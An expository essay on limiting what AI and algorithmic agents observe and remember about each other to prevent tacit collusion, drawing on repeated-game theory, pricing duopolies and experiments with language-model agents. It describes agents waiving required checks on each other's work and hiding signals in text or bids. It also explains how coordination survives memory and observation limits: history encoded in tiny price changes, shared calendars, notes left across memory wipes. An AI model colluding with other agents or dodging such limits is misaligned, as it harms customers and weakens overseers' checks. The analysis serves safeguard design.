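# Limiting what agents can observe and remember about each other as a safeguard against coordination

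## What tacit coordination needs from memory and observation

Tacit coordination happens when agents settle on behaviour that benefits them jointly, without agreeing to it or communicating about it. Economists have studied it mostly among firms. Two petrol stations on the same road, each able to read the other's sign, may both keep their prices high for years because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Software agents that set prices, bid in markets or check each other's work can also coordinate tacitly. One proposed safeguard is to restrict what these agents can observe and remember about each other.

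Economists usually write "tacit collusion", but Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, suggest that "tacit coordination" might suit lawyers better, since the firms need not communicate at all. It is also useful to distinguish the two words because much coordination is harmless or useful. Collusion here means coordination that benefits the agents at the expense of others, or of the rules they were given. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate. When people do, the agents can fail through miscoordination (same goal, incompatible actions) or conflict (different goals). Collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, such as in a market. It is a concern beyond pricing because many AI safety schemes have one system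 check another. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, for instance, studied language-model agents that waive required checks on each other's work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates tacit collusion, in which agents converge solely by observing each other's actions, from explicit collusion, in which they discuss strategy openly, and from a covert form in which they hide signals in text or bids. Someone who reads the agents' messages can catch open discussion, but tacit collusion leaves no messages to read. The example in that work is German retail petrol, where margins in markets with two or three stations rose by roughly 36% after the adoption of pricing algorithms that had no explicit channel between them. (Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper from the same research, give 28% for markets with two.)

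### A pricing duopoly

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each sets either a high or a low price in every round. Their profits, with firm A's first, are these:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A prices low** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

A single round of this game is called the stage game. If the firms play only one round, each earns more by pricing low, whatever the other does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the other prices high, and 5 instead of 2 if the other prices low. Both firms therefore price low and earn 5 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. The low price is the competitive benchmark, and any price above it is called supracompetitive.

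Repetition changes the sums. Let each firm follow a trigger strategy: price high until its counterpart (another agent whose actions affect its payoff) prices low, then price low for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which sums to 10/(1−δ). A firm that undercuts earns 14 once and 5 in every later round, or 14 + 5δ/(1−δ). Multiply both by (1−δ), and keeping to the high price pays when

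10 ≥ 14(1−δ) + 5δ, that is, when δ ≥ 4/9.

The threat behind this is credible, because once both firms price low neither does better by raising its price alone.

Ivaldi and colleagues relate the discount factor to an interest rate R by δ = 1/(1+R), so a discount factor of 4/9 corresponds to interest of 125% per round. A firm that resets its price every day has a discount factor far above this threshold. In their base case the threshold is 1/2, because the undercutting firm takes the whole market and the price war leaves no profit. With n firms it becomes 1 − 1/n, because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to gain. Experiments with language-model agents show the same dependence on patience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level while myopic ones priced competitively, and the outcome changed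 steadily with the discount factor the researchers specified.

The calculation also depends on an open-ended future. If both firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to charge a high price in it, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. But Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational is enough to restore the cooperative outcomes in a long but finite game.

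The same derivation applies to two agents that share a database, with "price high" replaced by "keep to a fair share of the queries" and "price low" by "flood the database with queries". The four pairs of numbers then describe restraint that everyone wants, and the threshold is still 4/9. The pricing case counts as collusion because of its effect on customers, who are not represented in the table. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call the difficulty of distinguishing collusion from good conduct the boundary problem and list it among the field's open challenges.

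The example illustrates a general result called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields any given set of average payoffs that the stage game can produce, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. (With three or more players, the version that Fudenberg and Maskin prove, in which players must also be willing to carry out their threats, needs a technical condition that most games meet.) In the duopoly, each firm can secure 5 by pricing low, so patient firms can sustain any feasible pair of averages above 5. They could average 10 each, or 8 each by taking turns to undercut. Pricing low forever is also an equilibrium, and as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory doesn't predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. The folk theorem therefore shows how high prices could be sustained, but not whether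 a given pair of agents will arrive at them. Some forms of coordination do not depend on past play.

### The three steps of enforcement

The threshold of 4/9 rests on the assumption that punishment follows every price cut. For that to happen, the other firm has to see the cut, remember it when it responds, and punish the firm that made it.

Economists have examined observation more closely than any other step. Ivaldi and colleagues stress the importance of what a firm can infer, which may be far more than it observes directly. In a duopoly with perfectly steady demand, a firm that suddenly loses half its sales knows that its rival has cut prices, even if it never sees the new price. Limits on observing actions, such as hiding prices, publishing them late, or adding noise, work only to the extent that they prevent inference as well as direct observation.

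An agent that starts every round with no memory cannot punish others for pricing low in earlier rounds. But removing memory may be harder than it looks, because the trigger strategy requires an agent to remember only one fact: whether anyone has priced low so far. A designer can try to erase that fact by capping memory at the last k rounds, which theorists call bounded recall, or by deleting the whole record in a memory wipe.

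When only two firms are coordinating, each knows whom to punish if the other deviates. In larger groups, coordination can depend on identifying the deviator. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for many players, the others hold down the deviator's payoff for a number of rounds and are then rewarded, because punishing hurts the punishers too. The *Compagnie Maritime Belge* litigation, which Ivaldi and colleagues cite, involved similarly targeted punishment. Shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's vessels. Such punishment requires knowing who deviated, which is easier to tell from each firm's figures than from industry totals, so hiding who did what prevents it. Identity also matters when agents change partners, because an offender escapes its record if its next partner cannot recognise it. Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024) lists as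 a separate research topic whether a group can sustain cooperation when its members keep changing partners.

A limit may weaken a step without removing it, and the duopoly shows what that buys. Suppose a price cut comes to light, to both firms at once, only with probability p, and otherwise the firms carry on as before. Undercutting gains 4 now and risks losing 5 in every later round, with probability p. The firm stays in line when 4 ≤ 5pδ/(1−δ), or

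δ ≥ 4/(4 + 5p).

With p = 1 this is the old threshold of 4/9. It rises to about 0.62 with p = 1/2 and to 0.8 with p = 1/5. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) uses a discount factor of 0.95 for its simulated firms, and at that value the high price survives as long as a price cut has slightly more than a 4% chance of being punished. This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which bad luck looks like a price cut and sets off a price war. False alarms make coordination less profitable, so the safeguard works somewhat better than the 4% figure suggests, but patient agents can still coordinate when many price cuts go unpunished.

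### Kinds of monitoring

Theorists use "monitoring" to mean what an agent learns about its counterparts' past actions. Monitoring is perfect if the agent learns all of those actions and imperfect if it gets only a noisy signal of them. Calzolari and colleagues model both in the same market, where firms choose how much to produce. Each firm sees its rival's past output in the perfect version, but only the last market price in the imperfect one. Because demand varies at random, a low price may mean either that the rival produced more or that demand was low.

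That price is a public signal, because both firms see the same figure. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) describes a similar setting, in which each electricity generator observes prices across the network and its own sales and profit, but not other generators' bids. Monitoring is private when each agent has its own signal. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) uses the standard example of secret price-cutting, where a firm offers a discount to one customer and its rival notices only a dip in its own sales. A firm that responds to such a dip with a price war cannot be sure the other firm knows why. Theorists have found these games much harder to analyse, because the players have no shared record on which to base their next move.

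Anyone who adds noise to what the agents observe therefore has to choose how much to add and whether all the agents get the same noisy figure or each gets its own. The folk theorem offers limited guidance here because, as Wolitzky notes, it holds monitoring fixed and lets patience grow. A designer usually wants to know what happens as monitoring gets worse for agents whose patience is fixed.

The distinction between payoff-relevant and payoff-irrelevant history bears on what a designer could remove without loss. The payoff-relevant state consists of the features of the present situation that affect current or future payoffs, whatever history lies behind them. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on payoff-relevant past events. In the duopoly, yesterday's prices do not change what today's prices will earn, so firms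 confined to Markov strategies would have no past events to condition on, and their only equilibrium is to price low in every round. Everything a trigger strategy uses is, in this sense, irrelevant to payoffs. Calzolari and colleagues make the same observation about their own market, where the past price does not affect profits but can still be used to coordinate.

This suggests a simple version of the safeguard, in which agents see only the payoff-relevant state. But outside such simple games, the same record is often both payoff-relevant and useful for coordination. An agent can use a counterpart's history of mistakes to decide how carefully to check that counterpart's next piece of work, but also to decide whom to retaliate against.

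### The proposal and its test

In a footnote, Calzolari and colleagues describe suppressing information about rivals' prices or outputs as one possible way to avoid algorithmic collusion. In their simulations, less precise observations reduced collusion but did not eliminate it. Hammond and colleagues find few proposals for mitigating collusion among AI systems. They point to a 2023 framework by Foxabbott and colleagues that treats the task as intervening on agents' actions, observations or rewards. Limiting information is an intervention on observations.

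Limits on what agents can observe and remember are appealing partly because they act before collusion occurs. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) notes that tacit collusion among humans is often lawful, and argues that the law tolerates it on the assumption that it is difficult, unstable and error-prone, which does not hold for AI agents. Where tacit collusion is lawful, a regulator cannot punish it afterwards, and changing the conditions under which agents interact is one of the few options left.

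The limits apply to the agents and need not apply to the overseer (the person, operator or authority that watches them and can see records they cannot). Idowu and colleagues list strong monitoring within the group among the conditions for stable collusion, and add that collusion thrives where outside monitoring is weak. Limiting what the overseer can see as well would therefore remove one condition that favors collusion but create another.

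A limit succeeds if it reduces harmful coordination at an acceptable loss of useful function. The reduction is hard to measure from prices alone, because high prices can have other causes. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained electricity-bidding agents in three market scenarios and then forced one agent to bid aggressively. In two of the three, the other agents lowered their bids for a while and then returned to their old ones, which is the pattern of punishment and forgiveness that collusion theory predicts. The researchers then retrained the agents with severely truncated memory and almost no weight on the future. The punishments vanished, but bids did not systematically fall, probably because bottlenecks in the grid gave the generators market power that did not depend on the agents' memory of past bids. Because the researchers changed both memory and patience, the experiment does not show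 which change ended the punishments. It does show that a safeguard can stop agents from punishing each other without much changing what customers pay.

The shared database is the reason for the second half of the test. Restraint in using it depends on the same threshold as the high price, 4/(4 + 5p), so a limit that lowers p enough to end the pricing arrangement would also end the restraint, unless the overseer can apply the limit to pricing alone.

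## Shortening what agents remember

Agents can punish each other for breaking from coordination only if they remember what happened, so the most direct safeguard is to erase their memory. In the pricing duopoly, erasing all of it ends the high price, but a single round of memory can be enough for the firms to sustain it.

### No memory at all

Suppose neither firm can let its price depend on anything that happened in earlier rounds. Write aₜ and bₜ for the prices that A and B set in round t, and u for A's profit in one round. Over the whole game A earns

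u(a₀, b₀) + δu(a₁, b₁) + δ²u(a₂, b₂) + …

B's later prices do not respond to aₜ, and neither do A's own, so aₜ affects only one term of this sum, δᵗu(aₜ, bₜ). A therefore does best by choosing the price that earns the most in each round, and the same goes for B. So in any equilibrium, each round's pair of prices must be an equilibrium of the stage game. The duopoly's stage game has only one equilibrium, in which both firms price low, so they price low in every round, however patient they are.

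A designer would have to check two assumptions behind this proof. The first is that profit in a round depends only on that round's prices, which is false when a price stays in force for more than one round. The second is that the agents cannot condition on the past. Deleting their logs may not ensure this for agents that learn, because their value estimates still change with experience.

Agents that remember nothing can still coordinate by taking turns if they share a calendar. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) counts a strategy that plays one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds as having a recall of zero rounds, because it ignores history. A calendar makes no difference in the duopoly, which has only one stage-game equilibrium, but it matters in games with several. Suppose two firms decide each week whether to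 serve a town that can support only one of them. A firm alone in the town earns 6, two firms lose 1 each, and a firm that stays away earns nothing. It is an equilibrium for either firm to serve the town while the other stays away. With a shared calendar, A can serve the town in odd weeks and B in even ones. Each then averages 3, the town faces a monopolist every week, and neither firm gains by entering in the other's week. Without the calendar, firms that remember nothing must follow the same strategy every week. In equilibrium, either one firm always serves the town and the other never does, or each enters with probability 6/7 and earns nothing on average.

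Sometimes a designer controls only one of the agents. In the duopoly, restricting one firm's memory is enough to prevent coordination. Suppose firm A has no memory and firm B remembers everything. B could threaten to punish A for undercutting, but A cannot punish B, because A's future prices do not depend on what B does. B therefore prices low in every round, and A's best reply is to price low too.

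Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, prove a version of this for the prisoner's dilemma, of which the duopoly is an example. If one player's chance of cooperating is the same after every outcome of the last round, the other does best by always defecting (here, pricing low). They build on Press and Dyson (2012), who showed that if a player with a short memory faces an opponent with a longer one, some opponent with an equally short memory would leave the player with the same score. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, similarly find that when a player reacts only to its opponent's last few moves, the opponent gains nothing by using any part of the history that the player ignores.

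There are two exceptions. The first arises when A's behaviour leaves B indifferent between two replies. B can then choose between them according to A's past conduct, and so reward or punish A without lowering its own payoff. This cannot happen in the duopoly, where pricing low is always strictly better for B in the current round. The second exception arises in groups of three or more. Mailath and Olszewski describe earlier work in which players with long memories coordinate their actions in a pattern that a player with a shorter memory cannot detect, and so push that player's payoff lower than they could by acting independently. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* shows that this effect is at most proportional to the ratio between the punishers' memory and the victim's. Capping the memory of only some agents in a group may therefore expose them to harsher threats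 from the rest.

### One round of memory

If each firm remembers only the last round, it could still price high when both firms priced high in that round and price low otherwise. This is a one-round version of the trigger strategy, which game theorists call grim trigger. A firm that undercuts earns 14 once. In the next round both firms see that someone priced low, so both price low and earn 5, and they do the same in every later round. These profits are the same as with unlimited memory, so the threshold is still δ ≥ 4/9. The shorter memory makes no difference here because each round of low prices leads both firms to price low again, even after they have forgotten the original cut.

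Grim trigger's weakness is that it almost never recovers from an error. Suppose each firm sets the wrong price by accident in 1% of rounds. The high price then lasts about 50 rounds on average and returns only when both firms set it by accident in the same round, about once in 10,000 rounds. In the long run, both firms price high in only 0.5% of rounds.

A different rule fixes this with the same memory: price high if both firms set the *same* price last round, and otherwise price low. A firm that undercuts earns 14. The prices now differ, so both firms price low for one round and earn 5. The prices now match again, so both go back to the high price. Undercutting gains 4 in the current round and loses 5 in the next, and after that nothing has changed. The firm stays in line when

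4 ≤ 5δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.8.

Both firms are willing to fight the one-round war, because a firm that priced high would earn 2 and trigger another round of war. With the same 1% error rate, both firms price high in 96% of rounds. Theorists call this rule win-stay, lose-shift, because a firm repeats its last price after a good profit (10 or 14) and switches after a poor one (2 or 5). To follow the rule, a firm needs to know only its own last price and profit.

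Remembering a second round lets the firms sustain a longer price war, which lowers the threshold. The table adds a rule, adapted from Mailath and Olszewski's general rule for two players, under which the firms hold a price war for two rounds and then return to the high price. Undercutting then costs a firm 5δ + 5δ².

| Price high if … | Rounds remembered | Smallest δ | Rounds in which both price high, with 1% errors |
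|---|---|---|---|
| both priced high last round | 1 | 0.444 | 0.5% |
| both set the same price last round | 1 | 0.800 | 96% |
| both priced high last round, or both priced low in each of the last two | 2 | 0.525 | 94% |

The thresholds leave out errors, which raise them slightly. Cutting memory from two rounds to one stops some firms from forgiving, such as those with a discount factor of 0.7. But agents that reprice every day have discount factors far above 0.8, so a one-round cap prevents nothing in their case.

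Agents that learn could plausibly find these rules. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) studies two players who take turns learning the best strategy against each other. An earlier analysis had found that, of the 16 strategies that remember one round and do not randomise, only three are optimal against themselves: grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, and always defecting. Ueda proves that such strategies remain optimal against themselves when both players can learn strategies with longer memories. So limiting agents to one round of memory, as some experiments with Q-learning agents do, leaves in place two cooperative equilibria, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, that agents with longer memories could also reach.

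Glynatsi and colleagues find the same for a simpler game, in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the other gains a larger amount b. A player who remembers only the other's last move can sustain full cooperation by always cooperating after the other cooperates and cooperating with probability at most 1 − c/b after the other defects. A player who counts defections over the last n rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one. If b is three times c, the drop per defection must be at least one third with a one-round memory and one ninth with a three-round memory. Cooperation is therefore possible with any memory of one round or more.

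In the same researchers' evolutionary simulations, where players copy strategies that do well, longer memories raised the average cooperation rate among players who tracked the order of moves, but not among those who only counted them. Shortening memory may make coordination rarer without making it impossible. However, these simulated players averaged their payoffs over an endless game, so they valued later payoffs as much as earlier ones.

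### Folk theorems for short memories

The duopoly has only two prices and two firms. For more complex games, the mathematician Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that limited memory might shrink the large set of outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Later work has mostly found otherwise.

Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, prove that the folk theorem still holds with one round of memory if the players' actions are fine-grained enough, because players can then encode the history in their current actions. Suppose two firms want to fight a five-round price war but remember only the last round, so they cannot count the rounds. They can price at 5.00 in the first round of the war, 5.01 in the next, and so on up to 5.04. A firm that sees 5.03 knows that one round is left. The extra cents cost almost nothing, and in a larger group another digit could record who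 started the war. More generally, if every player strictly prefers to comply with an equilibrium, small changes to the prescribed actions will not upset it, and the players can use those changes to record the history.

For a designer, this means that the effect of a memory cap depends on how precise the actions can be. The three economists also show that when only a few actions are possible, players who remember one round may be unable to sustain any efficient outcome (one where no alternative is better for everybody), even if they are almost perfectly patient. Allowing prices only in whole euros, for example, would make a memory cap harder to get around.

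With few actions and a longer but still limited memory, the difficulty is that old evidence drops out of view. Let the firms in the duopoly take turns to undercut, so that each averages about 8, and let each remember three rounds. They follow the rotation as long as the last three rounds fit it, and otherwise price low. Now suppose the last three rounds were these:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds ago | low | low |
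| Two rounds ago | low | high |
| Last round | high | low |

The oldest round does not fit the rotation, so both firms should price low as punishment. But if B prices high, as the rotation requires, it gives up only 3 (earning 2 instead of 5). The oldest round then drops out of memory, the last three rounds look like an unbroken rotation, and B goes back to averaging 8 instead of 5, so B will not carry out the punishment.

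*The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) shows that neither lengthening the memory nor amending the rule solves this problem. If the firms agree to resume the rotation in such cases, the same temptation appears one round earlier, then one round before that, and so on until the rule punishes nothing.

Groups can also have trouble identifying who deviated. In an example with three players, each player's punishment is the outcome it likes least. A player being punished can keep deviating so that the group plays the same joint action every round, and either of the others could have produced that joint action by deviating from a different punishment. After as many rounds of this as the group can remember, nobody can tell whom to punish. Sabourian's 1998 work had avoided this problem by assuming that any two joint actions the strategies prescribe differ in what at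 least three players do. After a single deviation, the group's behaviour is then still closer to the intended joint action than to any other prescribed one, much as an error-correcting code lets a receiver repair one wrong digit.

Both teams of theorists found ways around these problems for games with few actions. Mailath and Olszewski set aside certain rounds in advance for announcements. In the duopoly, both firms could price high every twentieth round if the rotation is intact and low if it is not. A firm then needs to remember only back to the last announcement. The method fails if the agents have no common clock. Barlo and colleagues avoid the need for a clock by building recognisable sequences of actions into each path of play. They compare these sequences to rituals that the players perform every so often. The required bound on memory depends only on how closely the players want to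 approximate a given outcome.

These constructions show what is possible, but two pricing agents seem unlikely to stumble on most of them. Barlo and colleagues call their own sequences complicated, especially with more than two players. A cap on memory probably hinders elaborate arrangements, such as rotations and targeted punishments, more than the theorems suggest, but it does much less to stop two agents that only need to match each other's price.

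The results so far assume that agents see each other's actions perfectly. Noise can make a short memory far more restrictive. In a 2005 paper that Barlo and colleagues summarise, Cole and Kocherlakota studied a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. For some payoffs and noise levels, players with finite memory have only one equilibrium in which they always act alike, which is to defect in every round however patient they are, whereas unlimited memory allows others. Hörner and Olszewski later proved a folk theorem for short memories under noise by letting the players act differently from each other, given a rich enough set of signals. But their players need longer memories as they become more patient, so the theorem does not cover very patient agents whose memory is capped at a fixed length.

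When noise differs from agent to agent, a short memory can help colluders. Mailath and Morris proved that when players' views of a public signal begin to diverge slightly, an equilibrium survives if every player has a strict reason to comply and the strategies use bounded recall. Equilibria that rely on unlimited recall typically do not survive. These proofs led to Mailath and Olszewski's interest in bounded recall. If two agents disagree about what happened a hundred rounds ago and still act on it, they may never coordinate again, but with a five-round memory the disputed round soon stops affecting their choices. A designer who caps memory in a noisy market might therefore make the remaining coordination more stable.

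### When the present state can carry a threat

The alternative to counting rounds is to show agents only the payoff-relevant state. For games in which everyone sees past actions, Maskin and Tirole define that state by sorting possible histories into groups. Two histories belong in the same group if each player has the same available actions after both and ranks plans for the rest of the game the same way, provided the other players treat the two histories alike. They use as few groups as this condition allows. A Markov strategy prescribes the same behaviour after every history in a group. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies from which no player wants to deviate after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

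The definition excludes what Maskin and Tirole call bootstrapping, where each player conditions on something only because the others do. Grim trigger is purely bootstrapping, since a firm that follows it responds to last round's prices only because its counterpart will too. Without bootstrapping, firms that set prices simultaneously are left with the low price.

This changes when prices stay fixed for a while, because a rival's current price then affects what a firm can earn today. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) models such a market. Two firms with identical products take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two rounds. The firm with the lower price gets all the customers, and if the prices are equal, the firms split them. A firm using a Markov strategy considers only its rival's current price.

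In their worked example there are seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and production is free. The monopoly price is 3/6. Total profit is proportional to 9 at that price, 8 at 2/6 and 5 at 1/6. The following replies form an equilibrium for patient firms:

| Rival's current price | Reply |
|---|---|
| 3/6 or more | 3/6 |
| 2/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | stay at 1/6 with probability β, otherwise return to 3/6 |
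| 0 | 3/6 |

A firm that keeps its price at 3/6 earns 4.5 in every round. If it undercuts to 2/6, it takes the whole market and earns 8. The rival then cuts to 1/6, and the firm earns nothing. It can then do no better than return to 3/6, which earns nothing for one more round because the rival is still at 1/6. After that the rival also returns to 3/6, and both earn 4.5 again. Over the three rounds, the firm has made 8 instead of 13.5. With a discount factor δ, undercutting to 2/6 doesn't pay when 4.5(1 + δ + δ²) ≥ 8, which means δ above about 0.51.

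The probability β, about 0.43 for very patient firms, makes a firm facing a price of 1/6 indifferent between continuing the price war and raising its price. Each firm would like the other to raise its price first. The price war must last long enough to deter undercutting, but not be so costly that the rival would refuse to fight it.

The agents in this market remember nothing. The low price still on display provides the information that memory provided before, so deleting the agents' records would have no effect. Maskin and Tirole also find equilibria in which prices never settle. The firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price, a pattern called an Edgeworth cycle. Even in a symmetric equilibrium of this kind, the firms together average at least half the monopoly profit if they are patient enough. No Markov perfect equilibrium of the model brings profits down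 to the competitive level. Confining agents to the payoff-relevant state therefore rules out competitive prices here, although it guarantees them when firms set prices simultaneously.

A standing price does not sustain high prices in every market. Suppose the firms in the running duopoly take turns setting prices, with the same two prices and profits as before. Undercutting is unprofitable only if the price war that follows is costly enough. But then a firm facing a low price would rather raise its own, earning 2 for one round and 10 after that, than keep fighting. Its rival knows this and undercuts, so no Markov perfect equilibrium keeps both prices high, however patient the firms are. The firms in Maskin and Tirole's example avoid this problem because they can fight at intermediate prices. Coarser prices could therefore help here too, as could a rule that makes all agents set prices at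 the same time and for the same period. That rule stops a standing price from acting as a threat, although agents that remember the last round could then use grim trigger instead.

### Small private shocks

Maskin and Tirole simply assume that firms use Markov strategies. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, prove that in some games agents with short memories have to. They make three main assumptions:

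- Only one agent moves at a time.
- Every agent, except possibly one, loses sight of events more than some fixed number of rounds back.
- The equilibrium survives small random shocks to the agents' payoffs. Each agent sees only its own shocks, and they are independent across agents and from one round to the next.

If a past event has no effect on payoffs, it doesn't change what the last agent that could still respond to it expects from any given action, because no later move depends on the event. Without the shocks, this agent might be exactly indifferent between two actions and could choose between them based on the event. The shocks almost always make one action strictly best, and that action is the same whether or not the event happened, so the agent ignores the event. Nobody will then respond to the event after the previous agent moves, so that agent ignores it for the same reason. This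 repeats for each earlier agent, back to the event itself. An agent therefore gains nothing from unlimited memory, because everyone it deals with has stopped responding to the distant past.

The leading example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each round. If the newcomer enters, the store chooses whether to fight or give way. Each newcomer knows only what happened in the previous round. Without shocks, some equilibria deter entry. In these, the store plans to fight half the time, whatever has happened, which leaves newcomers indifferent about entering. They can then stay out by default and enter more often after a round in which the store gave way, just often enough to make fighting as attractive to the store as giving way. With small shocks, newcomers are no longer indifferent, so they have no reason to respond to what the store did last time. The store then has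 no reason to fight, and newcomers enter in every round.

Bhaskar and colleagues have in mind families, or firms that pass from one owner to the next, where each generation cares about the long run but observes only what happens in its own time. An agent whose operator regularly wipes its memory is in much the same position. But their model leaves out communication, so it does not cover a wiped agent that can leave notes for itself. They conjecture that owners who sell their firms could not pass on distant history truthfully, because each would report whatever history raised the sale price, but an agent writing notes for itself does not have this incentive to lie.

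The proof also requires that what agents observe about a round depends only on that round's action. Cooperation can return if agents see only a combined record of several rounds. In another of the paper's examples, each agent can give up 1 to give its predecessor 2, and sees only the sum of the last two contributions. Each agent contributes only if the sum is 2. An agent that sees a sum of 1 cannot tell which of the previous two agents failed to contribute. If it believes the most recent one did, it has no reason to contribute, because its successor would also see a sum of 1 and give nothing. The threat to withhold therefore holds even with small shocks. If the agents saw the two contributions separately, they would contribute nothing.

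The condition that matters most for pricing is that agents move one at a time. When both firms set prices at the same moment, each can price low because it expects the other to do so in that round, and last round's prices are enough to coordinate those expectations. With δ above 4/9, a firm following grim trigger strictly loses by departing from it after any history, so sufficiently small shocks do not change what it does. If the firms take turns, the theorem can exclude punishments for past prices that no longer affect profits, but it does not exclude Markov equilibria in which the threat of punishment depends only on prices still in effect. Bhaskar and colleagues note that their argument does not cover Maskin and Tirole's model exactly, because a firm whose price is too high sells nothing, so a shock to its costs has no effect. The argument does apply when the two products differ enough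 that the higher-priced firm keeps some customers.

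## Blurring, delaying or hiding what agents see

A designer can leave agents' memory intact and instead degrade what they learn about each other's actions by adding noise, delaying the information or withholding it. In the simplest markets this makes coordination harder, although patient agents can coordinate despite a good deal of noise. In other markets it makes coordination easier, and several real cartels deliberately hid their members' sales figures from one another.

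### Punishing bad luck

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could keep its members from overproducing when demand is uncertain. As in the noisy version of Calzolari and colleagues' market, a firm sees only the market price and cannot tell overproduction from weak demand. If the firms ignored low prices, each would overproduce, so they have to start a price war whenever the price drops far enough. In equilibrium no firm overproduces, so only weak demand triggers price wars.

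The running duopoly example shows the losses this causes. Suppose the firms no longer see each other's prices, and their actual profits vary with demand around the averages in the table. After each round, both firms see the same signal, either good or bad. A bad signal arrives with probability p = 0.1 if both priced high, and with a larger probability q if one of them undercut the other. The firms price high until the first bad signal, then price low permanently. Their discount factor δ is 0.9.

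Let V be a firm's average profit per round under this arrangement, with later rounds discounted. The firm earns 10 now. From the next round it can expect V if the signal was good and 5 if it was bad:

V = 10(1−δ) + δ[(1−p)V + 5p], which gives V − 5 = 5(1−δ)/(1−δ+δp).

Undercutting gains 4 in the current round and raises the chance of a price war from p to q. The firm stays in line when 4(1−δ) ≤ δ(q−p)(V−5), or

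4(1−δ+δp) ≤ 5δ(q−p).

The left side is 0.76. With q = 0.3, the right side is 0.9, so the high price holds. With q = 0.25, the right side is 0.675, and the firms charge the low price from the start. Even with q = 0.3, the high price lasts only ten rounds on average, and V is about 7.6 instead of 10.

The firms can improve on this by starting a price war after only some bad signals, provided a public random draw determines which ones for both firms. With q = 0.3, reacting to three bad signals in four is just enough to deter undercutting, and V rises to 8. If both firms always react alike, the highest V they can reach is 10 − 4p/(q−p). This limit does not depend on δ, so greater patience cannot close the gap between 8 and 10. Patience can still help the firms reach the limit. With q = 0.25, they can sustain the high price again once δ is at least 0.92. But if q is 1.8 times p or less, a high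 price brings no gain over a low one, however patient the firms are.

Most of the noise's effect on collusion comes from false alarms. If p were zero, firms with δ = 0.9 could keep the high price even if 91% of price cuts went unnoticed. With p = 0.1, they can keep it only if no more than 73% go unnoticed. A designer who adds noise should therefore prefer noise that sometimes makes a cooperating agent appear to have defected over noise that only hides some defections.

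The economist Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that blurring a public signal can't help colluders. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first produces the second, and Kandori showed that a more informative public signal either enlarges the set of average payoffs that the players can sustain or leaves it unchanged. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, extend the result to markets where demand and costs change, and explain that players with a sharp signal can always agree to act on a blurred version of it. If the duopolists saw every price cut, they could recreate the noisy game by using a public random draw to declare a "bad signal" after 30% of cuts and after 10% of rounds without a cut.

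The proof requires that everyone sees the same signal and responds only to public information, and that the firms know current demand and costs. Under those conditions, blurring the signal cannot help the colluders, though it may have no effect.

### Frequent moves and noisy totals

Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved something much stronger in 2007. They study two firms that sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. As the time between moves shrinks towards zero, the best profits the firms can sustain fall to the competitive level, provided that

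- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
- the firms can change their output quickly in response to it; and
- the public signal depends only on total output, and not on who produced it.

This is surprising because quick reactions usually help a cartel by giving a cheating member less time to profit. But a firm that decides every few minutes whether to start a price war must base each decision on only a few minutes of noisy prices.

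To see how much this matters, suppose that cheating lowers a month's average price by one standard deviation of that month's noise, and that a price war costs a firm twenty times what it gains by cheating for a month. To deter a month of cheating, the firms need a test that raises the chance of war by five percentage points when somebody cheats. If they decide a hundred times as often, cheating between two decisions gains only a hundredth as much, so the test can be a hundred times weaker. However, the evidence becomes noisier too, and the best available test sets off many more wars by mistake:

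| Time between decisions | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| one month | 18 years |
| 7 hours | 8 months |
| 4 minutes | 24 days |

If the duopoly's profits are monthly, the high price earns each firm an extra 5 a month and a price war costs it 80. A war every 18 years would cost an average of about 0.4 a month, but one every eight months would cost about 10, which is more than the high price brings in.

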